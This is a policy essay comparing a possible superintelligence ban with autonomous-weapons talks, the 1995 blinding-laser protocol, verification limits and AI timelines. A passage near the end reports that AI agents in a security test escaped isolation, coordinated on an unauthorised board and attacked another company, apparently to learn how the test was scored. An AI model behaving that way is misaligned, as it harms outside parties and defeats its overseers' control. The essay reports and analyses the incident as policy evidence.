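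Better training methods would weaken the inspections as well as the compute limit. If efficiency tripled every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control. The 16-chip threshold would fall to about five chips after one year and two after the next. Midway through the third year it would reach a single H100, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that, and think it would be wrong to try. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

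The system therefore depends on restricting research, which is harder to check than chips. A few people with ordinary computers could develop a new method and give off no more heat than any other office. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and putting auditors in some organisations. This might work for the staff of large companies, but it would work much less well against a government that had hired twenty of them for a secret project.

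### The cost of one violation

If inspectors missed a thousand illegal autonomous drones, the state that owned them might win a battle or kill many civilians. But the drones would add little to an arsenal of hundreds of thousands, and the rest of the treaty would survive. Russell's swarm of a million would be more dangerous, and the danger is greater than inspectors usually assume, because an army with a million legal, piloted drones could convert them with a software update, perhaps within hours. Even that would be a disaster on the scale of a war, and other states could recover from it.

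Scher and colleagues compare building even one superintelligence outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Most experts regard the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons. If supporters of a superintelligence ban are right about the danger, a ban with four such failures would have failed completely.

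This requires a very high detection rate. Suppose ten secret projects start during the ban, and inspectors have the same independent chance of catching each one in time.

| Chance of catching each project | Chance that at least one escapes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

No arms inspectorate can promise to catch 99.9% of secret projects, but an undetected project would not necessarily succeed. If each undetected project had a 5% chance of producing superintelligence, inspectors who caught only 80% of projects would leave a 1% risk of disaster per project. That is the same risk as if they caught 99% of projects and every undetected one succeeded. How good inspections must be therefore depends on how hard it is to build superintelligence with a thousand hidden chips, which nobody knows.

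Inspectors would also have more time to catch a secret AI project, which would probably have to stay hidden for months or years while it bought chips, drew power and employed people who might talk. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding it each month, it would have an 8% chance of lasting two years. An illegal program on a drone may exist for only a few minutes before the attack. States could give inspectors even more time by destroying their AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the use of today's AI.

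A ban on superintelligence is therefore technically easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, as long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, a few companies make those chips, and the restrictions on research hold. If any of these conditions changes, inspectors could end up searching for software on ordinary machines, as they would with drones. Even if all three held, verification would be a bigger obstacle to a superintelligence ban than to a weapons treaty. States could sign a weapons treaty without inspections and tolerate some cheating. A government that feared even one secret superintelligence project could not give up its own work on those terms, so Washington and Beijing would have to let in each other's inspectors before the ban was of much use to either.

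## Campaign pressure and the ban on blinding lasers

The parties to the CCW, where talks on autonomous weapons have stalled, once banned a weapon before armies used it widely. On 13 October 1995 they adopted a protocol on blinding lasers. Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state bound by the protocol had ever broken it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have cited the protocol as a model.

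### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked on the ban as a lawyer for the ICRC, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed any rule. Most governments paid no attention because they thought such lasers were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Engineers explained how lasers destroy parts of the retina, and doctors and psychiatrists compared sudden blindness with other war injuries. The ICRC needed the comparison because opponents argued that a soldier is better off blinded than killed.

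The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came when France asked in 1993 for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed hard until the plans left room for a new protocol. The ICRC replaced its thick volume of expert reports with an eight-page brochure, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Associations of veterans, doctors and blind people joined the call for a ban.

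In 1995 two products ended the indifference of officials who had expected blinding lasers only in the distant future, if at all. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia, and its leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser. Its stated purpose was to jam enemy sights, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

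The United States was the only country to oppose a protocol outright at the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen had already written to the Clinton administration in favour of a ban. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, some of them dormant, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. After a high-level review, Perry announced on 1 September that American forces would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and that he supported negotiations. On 5 October, while delegates were still meeting in Vienna, the army received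 orders to cancel its rifle laser.

The campaign against blinding lasers relied more on lawyers, doctors and legislators than on mass public support. Doswald-Beck notes that landmines received far more public attention. The pressure influenced a few officials, especially in the Pentagon, when they had to decide whether to buy the weapon.

### What armies gave up

The protocol prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind people who are using the naked eye or wearing ordinary glasses. The ICRC had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would accept only a rule about lasers. Delegates then argued over the word "specifically", which France took to mean "exclusively". That reading would have allowed any laser with a second use. The ICRC persuaded delegates to state that the ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's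 "sole combat function" or "one of" several. Delegates settled nearly the whole text in four half-day sessions between 26 September and 5 October.

They could work quickly partly because they left so much legal. Armies kept their laser range-finders and the lasers that guide bombs, and a soldier who accidentally blinds someone with one of these does not break the rule. Britain had warned that a stricter text would force it to restrict such equipment, making its weapons less accurate. Armies may also aim lasers at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this cannot excuse aiming one at binoculars, since the beam would blind the person holding them without affecting the binoculars. States may not transfer blinding lasers, but they may still produce them. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but four objected because they thought a production ban would require inspections.

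Crootof explains that blinding lasers might have been effective, but armies could also stop a soldier from aiming by using dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. Governments also knew exactly which capability they were giving up. They kept the right to kill soldiers with a laser but not to blind them for life, a distinction she calls morally bizarre.

*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to CCW delegates, also argues that militaries concluded they would be safer if nobody had blinding lasers. The weapons would have cost about as much as a rifle and spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. The ICRC's experts expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 to 30 years at most.

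Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. That may be a slight overstatement, because the CIA has attributed more than 4,000 eye injuries among Iranian soldiers in the 1980s to Iraqi lasers, and thought Iraq had used some of them to cause casualties. But no army relied on blinding lasers, so no government had to take them away from its soldiers.

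### Twelve conditions

Crootof combined her own study of past weapons bans with one by the legal scholar Sean Watts to identify twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. The table applies them to both weapons, with the answers on autonomous weapons updated to 2026.

| Condition that favours a ban | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly | No |
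| Armies have another way to do a similar job | Yes, with dazzlers | Not where people are too slow or would not survive |
| The weapon is familiar and its effects well understood | Yes | No |
| States have regulated it, or something like it, before | Unclear | No |
| It is unlikely to disrupt warfare or society | Yes | No |
| Armies have not yet adopted it | Yes | No |
| It causes needless suffering | Yes | Not necessarily |
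| It is indiscriminate by nature | No | Not necessarily |
| It alarms the public enough to start a campaign | Yes | Yes |
| Enough states are committed to a rule | Yes, after Perry's announcement | Many, but few of the main builders |
| The ban's scope is clear and narrow | Yes | Partly, since the September text |
| Others can identify violations | Yes, from the injuries | Seldom |

Blinding lasers meet nine of the conditions. Autonomous weapons clearly meet only one, public alarm, which was also the only one Crootof counted in their favour in 2015. Human Rights Watch had acknowledged in its memorandum that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, while blinding lasers would not have, and concluded that this made a preemptive ban more urgent. Crootof replied that the same difference makes states less willing to accept one. Both can be right, because a ban can be urgent even if the Pentagon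 or the Russian defence ministry will not agree to it.

The conditions are tendencies drawn from a small number of bans, and several of them measure nearly the same thing, how useful the weapon is. Anti-personnel landmines fell far short of some of them, because armies had owned mines for generations and considered them indispensable, but most states still banned them in 1997. The largest owners did not join, so the conditions may predict which states will join a treaty better than whether there will be one.

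Crootof expected that states might still regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them, and she suggested a framework convention to which they could add rules on responsibility and proliferation. The two-tier text that the expert group adopted eleven years later is closer to her advice than to the total ban that campaigners were then asking for.

### The landmine model

Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch wrote that the campaign to ban autonomous weapons modelled itself on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (*The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*). The landmine campaign's main argument was that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, and critics of autonomous weapons made the same argument about those weapons from the start.

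Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists who support a ban, think the campaign was mistaken to rely on the charge that autonomous weapons can't tell soldiers from civilians. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they argue that this will always be true of mines, but that engineers may one day build a machine that makes the distinction well enough. The campaign would then lose its reason for a ban. The charge also implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares everyone else, and it invites governments to settle for restricting the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the open sea.

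The landmine campaign also had victims to show. Field hospitals counted the injured, and photographs of people who had lost legs made the figures hard to ignore. A mine is a distinct object that causes recognisable injuries, whereas autonomy is only a feature of a weapon. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach expects users to conceal that feature. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a person killed by a piloted one, so a photograph of the body can't show that the weapon was autonomous. Wallach adds that many people think some uses of autonomous weapons are morally acceptable, or even obligatory, because they save the lives of a country's own soldiers.

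The difference in military value between landmines and autonomous weapons is less clear than it looks. When the landmine campaign began, hardly anyone doubted that mines were useful. Campaigners and the ICRC then produced studies suggesting that mines had seldom affected the outcome of a war, and the doubt they helped create made their success possible. It would be hard to cast similar doubt on drones while armies in Ukraine depend on them every day.

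Campaigners have replied that they never intended to copy an earlier treaty exactly. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, acknowledges that no single earlier treaty is a sufficient model. It recommends taking suitable elements from several, because starting from nothing would slow the negotiations. Campaigners have also kept revising their methods. In May 2026, the clinic published *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, a guide to campaigning in hard times that covers messages, partners and tactics.

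Landmine campaigners left the CCW after one failed conference, and opponents of cluster munitions did the same ten years later. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* observed that campaigners against autonomous weapons, by contrast, had stayed through two five-year cycles, and it attributed part of the delay to the pandemic. By November 2026 they had stayed through a third.

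### Dignity, civilians or mass killing

Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. They argue that a machine that kills a person, soldier or civilian, treats that person as a data point, and that a society that hands killing over to machines stops bearing the moral burden of it. Some critics object that dignity is a vague concept, and they reply that lawyers routinely use "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering", which are also vague. Others object that the dead are equally dead whoever killed them. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that whether a person made the decision matters even more to the society doing the killing. A third objection is that the CCW deals with the law of war, in which dignity has a smaller place. They accept this, but expected the subject to move to another forum.

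Stuart Russell, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, also calls the emphasis on accidental killing a "strategic mistake", but he drew the opposite lesson. When Human Rights Watch asked for his support in 2013, he suggested a professional rule that computer scientists should not design algorithms that can decide to kill people. In 2015, he instead warned the delegates in Geneva about cheap mass killing. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and the British were not, probably because they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who developed such weapons.

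He had a precedent in President Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969 after concluding that a cheap means of mass killing would make the United States less secure. A post by the Future of Life Institute, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, compares the cost of killing with small drones to the cost of nuclear weapons. If a drone costs $100, half of them fail, and delivery doubles the price, each death costs $400. A hundred thousand deaths would cost $40 million, far less than developing a nuclear weapon. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the defences that a city under attack would develop.

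In July 2015 Russell and others published an open letter calling for a ban. It gathered 4,667 signatures from AI researchers and nearly 27,000 from other people, and the Financial Times supported it. But journalists kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator, which made the weapons look like fiction. So in 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which a company director demonstrates a palm-sized drone to an audience, and unknown attackers then use such drones to kill politicians and students. Millions of people watched it. Many of his colleagues thought the sales pitch was real, and pictures from the film began to replace the Terminator in the press.

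At the film's premiere in Geneva, the Russian ambassador asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners had helped him make this argument by initially estimating 20 to 30 years themselves, though Russell's colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. Governments had dismissed blinding lasers in the same way in 1986, but Norinco's leaflet proved them wrong while a ban was still possible. The dismissal of autonomous weapons was disproved only after armies had begun using them in battle.

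Of the three arguments, Russell's most resembles the one that worked on lasers, because it appeals to the interests of the states that would have to give something up. But it supports only a ban on small anti-personnel drones. At a meeting at Max Tegmark's house in Boston in late 2019, supporters and opponents discussed such a ban, which would set a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons. They took the idea from the 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Such a rule would meet more of Crootof's conditions than a total ban would. Russell calls it better than nothing, but he fears that accepting it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons.

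### What the polls measure

Polls have found majorities against both autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

| Where and when | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 1,000 adults (YouGov) | They opposed completely autonomous weapons in war | 55% |
| 28 countries, 2020 | Roughly 500 to 1,000 adults in most countries, online (Ipsos) | They opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war | 61% |
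| Britain, January 2025 | Over 2,000 adults (YouGov, for ControlAI) | They favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |
| United States, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults (for the Future of Life Institute) | Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be developed | 64% |

Russell counts the 61% as supporters of a ban, but Ipsos asked how people felt about the use of the weapons, not whether they wanted a treaty. Ipsos did explain that the weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike ordinary drones. Rosert and Sauer also cite a 2018 German poll in which 71% opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI, and they see growing resistance worldwide. The polls are poor evidence that resistance is growing, since they asked different questions in different countries.

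Poll results depend a good deal on wording. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans supported autonomous weapons more when the question mentioned that other countries were developing them, or that they would protect American troops. Mentioning a Chinese project would probably raise support for superintelligence in the same way. The American figure of 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. Campaign groups commissioned both polls on superintelligence, and both predate the events of 2026, which may have changed many people's minds.

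About three fifths of the public opposed autonomous weapons in 2020, but six years later no government had accepted a legal limit because of that opposition. An opinion poll does not show whether people would base their vote on the subject, and in most countries no minister has lost office over killer drones. A similar majority against superintelligence is therefore weak evidence that a ban is near. Candidates who won because of their position on AI would be much better evidence. The Future of Life Institute claimed after the American elections of November 2026 that "the pro-human movement is winning", but a campaign group is not the best judge of why people voted as they did.

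### Warnings from the builders

A campaign against superintelligence has no victims to photograph, and if its supporters are right, it cannot wait for any, because the first victims might be everyone. This puts it in a worse position than the landmine campaign, which had victims to show, and the laser campaign, which had few but could show men blinded by gas and ask people to imagine a laser causing the same injury. People understand blindness, but they have no comparable picture of humanity losing control of a machine, except from the films that Russell was trying to get away from.

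AI developers, however, say that their own product is dangerous, which drone makers have rarely done. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, as Scher and colleagues record. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and Miotti quotes his warning that its developers "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

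These warnings do not all deserve the same weight. A company that warns about its own technology may be sincere, but it also benefits from making the technology sound powerful, and new rules might burden smaller competitors more. Coxon gained nothing comparable and probably lost a lot of money, since NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. His resignation still shows only what he and his colleagues believed, whereas Norinco's leaflet persuaded governments because it advertised a weapon that already existed.

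The summer's incidents come closer to that kind of evidence. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

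No one died, and people stopped the agents once they knew. A government that opposes a ban can cite this as proof that control works. A supporter of a ban can reply that the developer learned of the attack after the victim did, and that more capable agents might hide better. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. That is an alarming example of software ignoring its limits, but it is far from an attempt to disempower humanity. Any incident that people survive and repair will be open to both interpretations.

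These events moved politicians faster than anything in the weapons campaign. Miotti notes that the British parliamentarians appealed for a ban three days after Coxon's warning, and quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The campaign against superintelligence had bills in two national legislatures within a year of its founding statement, while the campaign against autonomous weapons, founded in 2013, had 30 states declaring support for a treaty by 2021. But the British government rejected the parliamentarians' appeal, and Vance's remark has not changed American policy.

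### Pacing and prohibition

Several people who issued these warnings do not want a ban. In his essay, Amodei calls for outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between governments. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

Pacing would be close to the 2025 statement's prohibition if it meant that no company could take the next step until independent experts were satisfied that it was safe, since the prohibition also ends when certain conditions are met. But under pacing, companies carry on unless someone shows that they should stop, while the statement bars everyone from starting until there is broad agreement that it is safe to do so. With experts as divided as they are now, companies would keep building under pacing but not under the prohibition. Pacing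 also leaves many of the decisions to the companies, which have investors and competitors to think about.

It may still lead toward a ban. Evaluators already working inside the companies could later check that the companies had stopped, and governments that had coordinated on speed would find it easier to coordinate on a halt. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with modest steps. The danger for a ban's supporters is that a modest step satisfies politicians who would otherwise have done more. In Geneva in 2019, governments answered the demand for a treaty with eleven guiding principles that most of those governments already followed, and opponents of a treaty spent the next years arguing that nothing more was needed.

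By late 2026 the Future of Life Institute had stopped treating the companies' warnings as help. In September its policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI. He called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On 18 November, two months after Amodei's essay, the institute published a statement by public figures who condemned Anthropic for racing toward recursive self-improvement. The campaign will have trouble keeping the cooperation of its best witnesses because they are also its main targets.

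Weak public pressure would probably be somewhat less of an obstacle to a superintelligence ban than it has been to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners can cite warnings from the developers themselves, which they could never get from drone makers, and the incidents will probably continue. But the laser ban depended on the Pentagon's decision, under pressure from Congress, that American soldiers were better off if nobody had the weapon, and not on a majority of the public. To give up the laser, the army had to cancel one programme. A defence secretary who reached the same conclusion about superintelligence would have to persuade a president who has promised to encourage it, before anyone could demonstrate the finished product.

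## Diplomacy slower than the technology

In Inter Press Service's *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012), Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch cited the laser protocol as a ban on a weapon that armies had not yet widely produced or fielded. By late 2026 autonomous weapons no longer clearly met that condition, though there is less evidence of their use than many headlines suggest.

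### What armies already had

In April 2013 no army had what campaigners called a fully autonomous weapon, but several had machines that could fire without waiting for a person. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) lists the American Phalanx and C-RAM systems and Israel's Iron Dome, which all shoot down incoming missiles or rockets. Human Rights Watch excluded them from its proposed ban because they follow a fixed sequence in a predictable setting. The Harpy, which its Israeli manufacturer developed in the 1980s, fits that exemption badly because it can search an area for up to nine hours. So the proposed ban was preemptive only if the Harpy was not counted.

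In November 2017, the month the expert group first met, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reported that nearly all weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were still defensive and supervised by people. The only known offensive type was weapons that circle and wait for a target, like the Harpy. Target-recognition software worked much worse in cluttered surroundings or bad weather. Nineteen states then supported a preemptive ban, which would still have required armies to give up very little.

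### Steering a drone and choosing its target

Reports from Ukraine use the word "autonomous" for several things drone software can do. It can navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, point out a tank to the pilot, or steer the drone for the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked. None of these makes the drone an autonomous weapon, because a person still approves the attack.

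The Bumblebee, a small Ukrainian quadcopter, steers itself to a target that people have chosen. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one attacking a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where two ordinary drones had already failed because of Russian jamming. The navigator confirmed the building by checking the picture against a map, and the pilot locked on and flipped a switch. The drone then dived and hit the wall after losing contact with both of them. According to its maker, the Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

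The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study of such guidance by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that did the whole job by itself, from finding a target to attacking it.

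### Libya and Zaporizhzhia

Two attacks are strong candidates for exceptions. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had attacked retreating fighters near Tripoli a year earlier. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage along with the argument it started.

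The panel said the Kargu-2 could attack unaided but did not make clear whether one had. Howitzers and rocket artillery supported the same offensive, so it is hard to attribute a death to any one weapon. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used AI to identify targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London said only that an army could use a Kargu-2 that way.

There is better evidence about a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a small drone dived toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a nearby building and killed three people. Operators had sent the drone to the station, but Ukrainian officers and the specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that software then chose the target, probably propane tanks. The Insider reported this in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*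 (2026), citing The New York Times. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Investigators found no remote-control antennas on the Russian drones they recovered, but that alone does not show that software chose the targets. A drone on a preset route needs no antenna either, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. Stronger evidence comes from small Nvidia computers on some of the drones, which held unencrypted data that included the kinds of object the software had learned to attack. But Ukraine read this data from drones that had not exploded, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), so investigators partly inferred what the July drone was running. The investigators also belong to one side of the war,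 and Nvidia confirmed only that the photographed part was its own.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) slightly overstates the finding, since people had chosen the petrol station. The expert group's description excludes weapons sent against a target that a person has already picked. Russia could argue that its operators picked the station and the software picked only the point of impact. A critic would answer that a petrol station has customers in it, and that nobody decided to attack any particular tank there.

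Other cases rest only on claims. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone also selects its own targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Africanews mentions alarm over autonomous weapons in Sudan and the Middle East but describes no attack there. Deen lists strikes in Sudan that killed many civilians but gives no evidence that software chose the targets. Activists themselves told Africanews that armies had used autonomous drones only in select instances.

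| Date | Weapons | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Automatic missile defences and the Harpy are in service | CCW parties agree to a four-day informal meeting |
| March 2020 | Possible autonomous attack in Libya | The only agreed text is eleven non-binding principles |
| 2021 | UN panel reports on Libya (March) | Review conference gives no mandate to negotiate (December) |
| 2024 | Ukraine buys 10,000 drones with AI, equal to about 0.5% of that year's production | Expert group works on elements of an instrument |
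| Spring 2025 | Bumblebee passes 1,000 combat flights, with pilots choosing targets | Expert group drops "identify" from its draft, then restores it in December |
| July 2026 | Probable autonomous attack in Zaporizhzhia | Non-binding text in September; in November, two more years of drafting |

### How the bargain changed

In 2013 most governments could have accepted the proposed ban without retiring a weapon. Human Rights Watch warned that this would not last. It said that if other countries deployed autonomous weapons, American officials might believe they had to do the same, and might find the technology hard to give up once they had invested in it.

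The war in Ukraine has confirmed much of this. Units that fly drones with guidance software plan on using one or two per target instead of eight or nine, and no army would willingly go back. The main treaty proposals would not require armies to give up the software, because a person still picks the target. But an army with this software is close to having an autonomous weapon because, as the peace group PAX writes in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, "Human approval can easily be removed". McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting completely.

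Companies now also have products to sell. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100. Nvidia's computer costs a few hundred dollars, and the company says it cannot track each one through resellers. After the 2021 conference failed, Dawes (2022) predicted in *UN fails to agree on ‘killer robot’ ban* an autonomous equivalent of the Kalashnikov rifle that would be cheap and almost impossible to contain.

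Rivals also learn from each other. Russian specialists examined a damaged Bumblebee and concluded in two reports that the technology would be effective and that its uses would grow. A ban now, in the middle of a war, would require Russia to withdraw a weapon it is apparently testing in combat, and Ukraine to trust that it had done so.

In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), law professor Hitoshi Nasu thinks that weapons treaties work only when states share a political interest and a weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefit. On that view, every successful deployment of an autonomous weapon weakens the case for a treaty. The landmine ban is only a partial counterexample, since the states with the largest stockpiles didn't join.

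A ban on targeting people may be the last part of the original proposal that states could adopt before the practice becomes common. In August 2021 the ICRC told the expert group that its proposed rules were in line with how armies then used autonomous weapons, mostly against objects, in places without civilians and under close supervision. An attack on a petrol station in a city departs from that pattern, but even there the software was apparently looking for tanks of gas. Nobody has shown that any army routinely uses autonomous weapons to target people, although Nasu notes that the Kargu-2's makers built it to attack people.

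### From a ban to prohibitions and limits

The campaign's demand changed along with the weapons. In 2013 Human Rights Watch wanted an absolute prohibition on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, and the campaign was still asking for this in 2017. In 2021 the ICRC, which is not part of the campaign, called for new law based on the two-tier model. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) acknowledged that weapons which detect and attack targets from sensor data "have been around for years", and used ten examples to look for areas that might need regulation. By 2026 Human Rights Watch was praising a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations. Guterres asked the November conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

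The new demand is more realistic, and a navy can support it without losing its missile defences, but it is harder to put into a slogan. The original ban had exceptions too, but it mostly separated existing weapons from ones nobody had built. The two-tier approach has to classify weapons that armies already own or are testing, so each government can work out what it would lose.

### Two dates in 2028

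The expert group has until 2028 to finish its instrument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had already reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. The March 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has an interest in sounding close to meeting it.

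METR, an outside evaluator, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. For Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours, the longest that METR thinks its current tests can measure reliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. If that held for two years, the figure would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. At the slower 2019–2025 rate, a doubling about every seven months, it would reach about 170 hours, or a little over four weeks. Either change would be large within the time that the CCW has allowed for one draft. But the trend could slow, and these estimates are for tasks that models still fail half the time.

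Forecasts vary far more than these two rates do, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance that by 2027 an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date for the "first general AI system" stood at October 2032 in July. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

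Others doubt that current methods will get that far. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, and Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, however, has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. None of these forecasts is about superintelligence, which might come soon after the events they describe, long after, or never.

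The laser protocol took nine years from the first proposal. A superintelligence ban that took as long, counting from the October 2025 statement, would be ready in 2034. The weapons talks have lasted thirteen years so far without producing a treaty, and a ban that took thirteen years would be ready in 2038. That would leave a decade to spare if the median expert is right, but even 2034 would probably be too late if Metaculus's date or Clark's estimate is right.

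### When alarmed powers hurried

Much of the delay in Geneva came from governments' reluctance rather than slow drafting. Governments have moved quickly when they wanted to, especially after a fright. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and on 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their capitals. In July, their negotiators and Britain's took about ten days in Moscow to settle a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which the three countries signed on 5 August. That October both powers supported a General Assembly resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, a preemptive ban that became binding in a 1967 treaty. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took less than five months to adopt two conventions, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them.

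These examples are less encouraging given how little the governments gave up. The negotiators in Moscow built on test-ban talks that dated from the 1950s. They succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Both kept testing underground and adding to their arsenals. Weapons in orbit offered little that missiles on land and submarines did not. The Chernobyl conventions did not close any reactors. Each agreement either covered something states could check from a distance or required them to give up little that they valued.

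A hotline for AI fits this pattern, and the United States and China have already announced an incident channel, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A superintelligence ban does not, because it would require inspectors inside data centres and both powers would have to give up what at least one of them calls a race. The leaders in 1962 had also come close to a disaster that both already believed could happen. A comparable fright over AI might produce a treaty just as quickly, but supporters of a ban fear that an event frightening enough to convince everyone could also be irreversible.

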